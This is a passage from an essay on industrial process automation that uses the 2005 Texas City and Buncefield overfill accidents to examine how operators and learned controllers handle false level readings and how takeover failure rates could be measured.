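A low alarm count shows that operators have time to respond, but not that they are paying attention. Operators with few alarms also get less practice. Bainbridge noted that those who handle frequent alarms get plenty of experience controlling the process.

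### Texas City, March 2005

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured 180. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted 370 interviews. Its *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) explains how operators overfilled a distillation tower during startup while the level reading fell.

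The tower was 52 meters tall, but its level transmitter covered only 1.5 meters near the bottom. Once the liquid rose above that range, the reading followed the liquid's density instead of its level, and the density decreased as the furnace heated the liquid.

| Time | Level reading | Height implied by the reading | Actual height |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% | 2.6 m | 20 m |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% | 2.6 m | 30 m |
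| 12:42 p.m. | 80% | 2.4 m | 43 m |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% | 2.4 m | 48 m |

The control board operator thought the reading was accurate because the level normally dropped as the tower warmed up. A separate high-level alarm had failed overnight and nobody had noticed. The tower's gauge glass had been too dirty to read for several years. At 1:14 p.m. liquid ran over the top into the pipe leading to the relief valves. It shot out of a vent stack and formed a flammable cloud, which exploded at 1:20.

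Flow readings also indicated that the tower was filling. Feed was entering at 20,000 barrels a day, and an instrument showed 4,100 barrels a day leaving. The outflow reading was false too, as almost nothing was leaving, but the two figures still implied that the tower was gaining about 660 barrels an hour. The operator's screen for the departing product didn't show the feed, so he had to compare the two himself.

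The conditions resembled those in Bainbridge's argument. The night operator who had filled the tower left before his shift ended, and his successor got most of his information from one vague line in a logbook. The day operator was running three units and had probably worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 consecutive days. He had taken part in four startups in five years, and the refinery had no simulator for practicing more. The only supervisor with experience of the unit left at 10:47 for a family emergency.

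However, automation had not eroded this crew's skills. They were running the startup by hand, and false readings, fatigue and poor communication explain more of what happened. The accident shows that experienced people can badly misjudge a process when their instruments are wrong. An operator who takes over after a sensor fault is in the same position.

### Buncefield, December 2005

Nine months later, a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield fuel depot, north of London. The resulting explosion and fire injured more than 40 people but killed no one. Courts later convicted five companies, according to the *Buncefield response* page of Britain's Health and Safety Executive.

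The COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the regulators' account of what caused the explosion, gives the timeline. Petrol began flowing into Tank 912 at 6:50 p.m. on 10 December. At 3:05 a.m. the level reading stopped rising, although the tank kept filling. The gauge's three alarms were all set above the frozen reading, so they couldn't sound. An independent switch should have stopped the flow at a higher level, but it didn't work because nobody had fitted the padlock that held its test lever in place. The tank was overflowing by 5:37, and the vapor cloud exploded just after 6:00.

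Supervisors at the depot controlled filling by waiting for alarms, so they could not tell a frozen gauge from a night without problems. They could fully view only one tank at a time on screen, and the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of the stack. Shortly before the explosion, the flow in the pipeline rose from 550 to 900 cubic meters an hour without their knowledge.

The supervisors also had reason to distrust the gauge, which had stuck 14 times since the end of August. They sometimes freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle, but they didn't always record the fault, and the operations manager didn't know how often it happened. Some had started using a small alarm clock as an extra reminder that a tank was nearly full. The emergency stop button on their screen had never been connected, and several of them didn't know that. A plant that relies on someone switching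 off its AI should therefore test the switch regularly.

### What this means for a controller of level

Neither accident involved a learned controller, but a learned controller or a PID loop holding a level could have made both mistakes. At Buncefield, software filling the tank to a target would have kept the inlet open because the reading stayed below the target. At Texas City, software holding the reading at 97% would have treated the fall to 78% as a loss of liquid and kept the outlet shut.

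Training a controller on past data wouldn't necessarily have prevented the second mistake. The CSB found that most startups of the Texas City unit had high liquid levels, because operators deliberately kept the level above the procedure's target to protect the furnace. A controller trained on those records would have learned that high levels were normal.

Simple checks would probably have worked better. Tank 912 held 6,000 cubic meters, so a flow of 550 cubic meters an hour should have raised its level by about 1.5% of capacity every ten minutes. Comparing the gauge reading with this expected rise could have triggered an alarm more than two hours before the overflow, unless tankers were removing petrol as fast as it arrived. The accounts differ on whether the depot already had such an alarm. According to the Competent Authority, later versions of the gauging system could raise one. The European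 Commission's Joint Research Centre describes a similar alarm that was already installed but apparently not set up correctly for Tank 912.

The independent trip that should stop a process when its controller is wrong needs the same care. Texas City's tower had no automatic shutdown for high level, and Buncefield had one that didn't work.

A clean accident record would not yet be strong evidence that learned controllers are safe. If the two AI systems at Kawasaki and those at Yokkaichi and Fadhili have stayed in service, they had about 12 years of combined operation by late 2026. At the IEC 61511 rate of one dangerous failure every 11 years, there would still be about a one-in-three chance of no dangerous failures in that time. Most failures would also end with a trip or an operator stepping in, so the public might never hear of them. Before the 2005 explosion at Texas City, the vent stack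 had released flammable material in eight serious incidents, and neither BP nor the previous owner had investigated them.

### The case for steadier control

People also cause upsets, and a controller that prevents upsets leaves fewer emergencies to handle. Texas City also supports this argument. The startup procedure required the outlet valve to be in automatic with a target of 50%, but the operator closed it by hand. The false reading never fell below 78% that morning, so an automatic loop set to 50% would have kept opening the valve. Most of the 19 startups in the previous five years had also departed from the written procedures, which software would have followed whether they were good or bad.

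Help from AI would be most valuable during startup, when process safety incidents are five times as common as in normal operation, according to an industry estimate cited by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board. But if AI, like most model predictive control, doesn't run during startup, operators lose everyday practice and still have to handle the most dangerous period themselves.

Automation can also make the job better. Bainbridge cites a preliminary study by Ekkers and colleagues (1979) that linked controllable processes with less stress and better health among operators, whether people or good automatic systems were in control. Petromidia's owner says advanced process control (APC) has freed operators from adjusting temperatures, pressures and flows by hand, so they now set quality targets and the software recalculates the settings every minute. Learned controllers could plausibly lighten the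 workload too, although the company's account concerns only APC.

### Data that would settle the question

Whether AI makes takeover more or less dangerous depends on how often operators must take over and how often they then fail. The real figures aren't public, so the ones here are invented. Suppose a column under manual control has 20 upsets a year that need quick action, and operators mishandle 1% of them, or 0.2 a year. If an AI cuts the upsets to four a year, including any it causes, the plant is safer as long as operators mishandle fewer than 5% of those. If they mishandle 10%, the total doubles to 0.4 a year, even though the column runs more smoothly almost every day.

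The first number would come from plant records. Companies could log every time an operator switches the AI off, with the reason, the state of the process, the time since the first sign of trouble and the result. Records from before the AI was installed would give the baseline, if the feed and equipment hadn't changed much.

Real emergencies are too rare to show how often operators fail to take over, so plants would need to run tests. A plant could give its operators a simulated fault without warning, late in a quiet shift, and repeat the test each year as their last experience of manual control becomes more distant. It could also randomly assign some operators to run the column by hand for an hour each shift, a practice Bainbridge suggested in 1983, and compare them with colleagues who leave the AI on. Such a study would need about 75 tests in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting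 a difference between failure rates of 5% and 20%. One column has too few operators to complete that many tests quickly, so several plants would have to pool their results.
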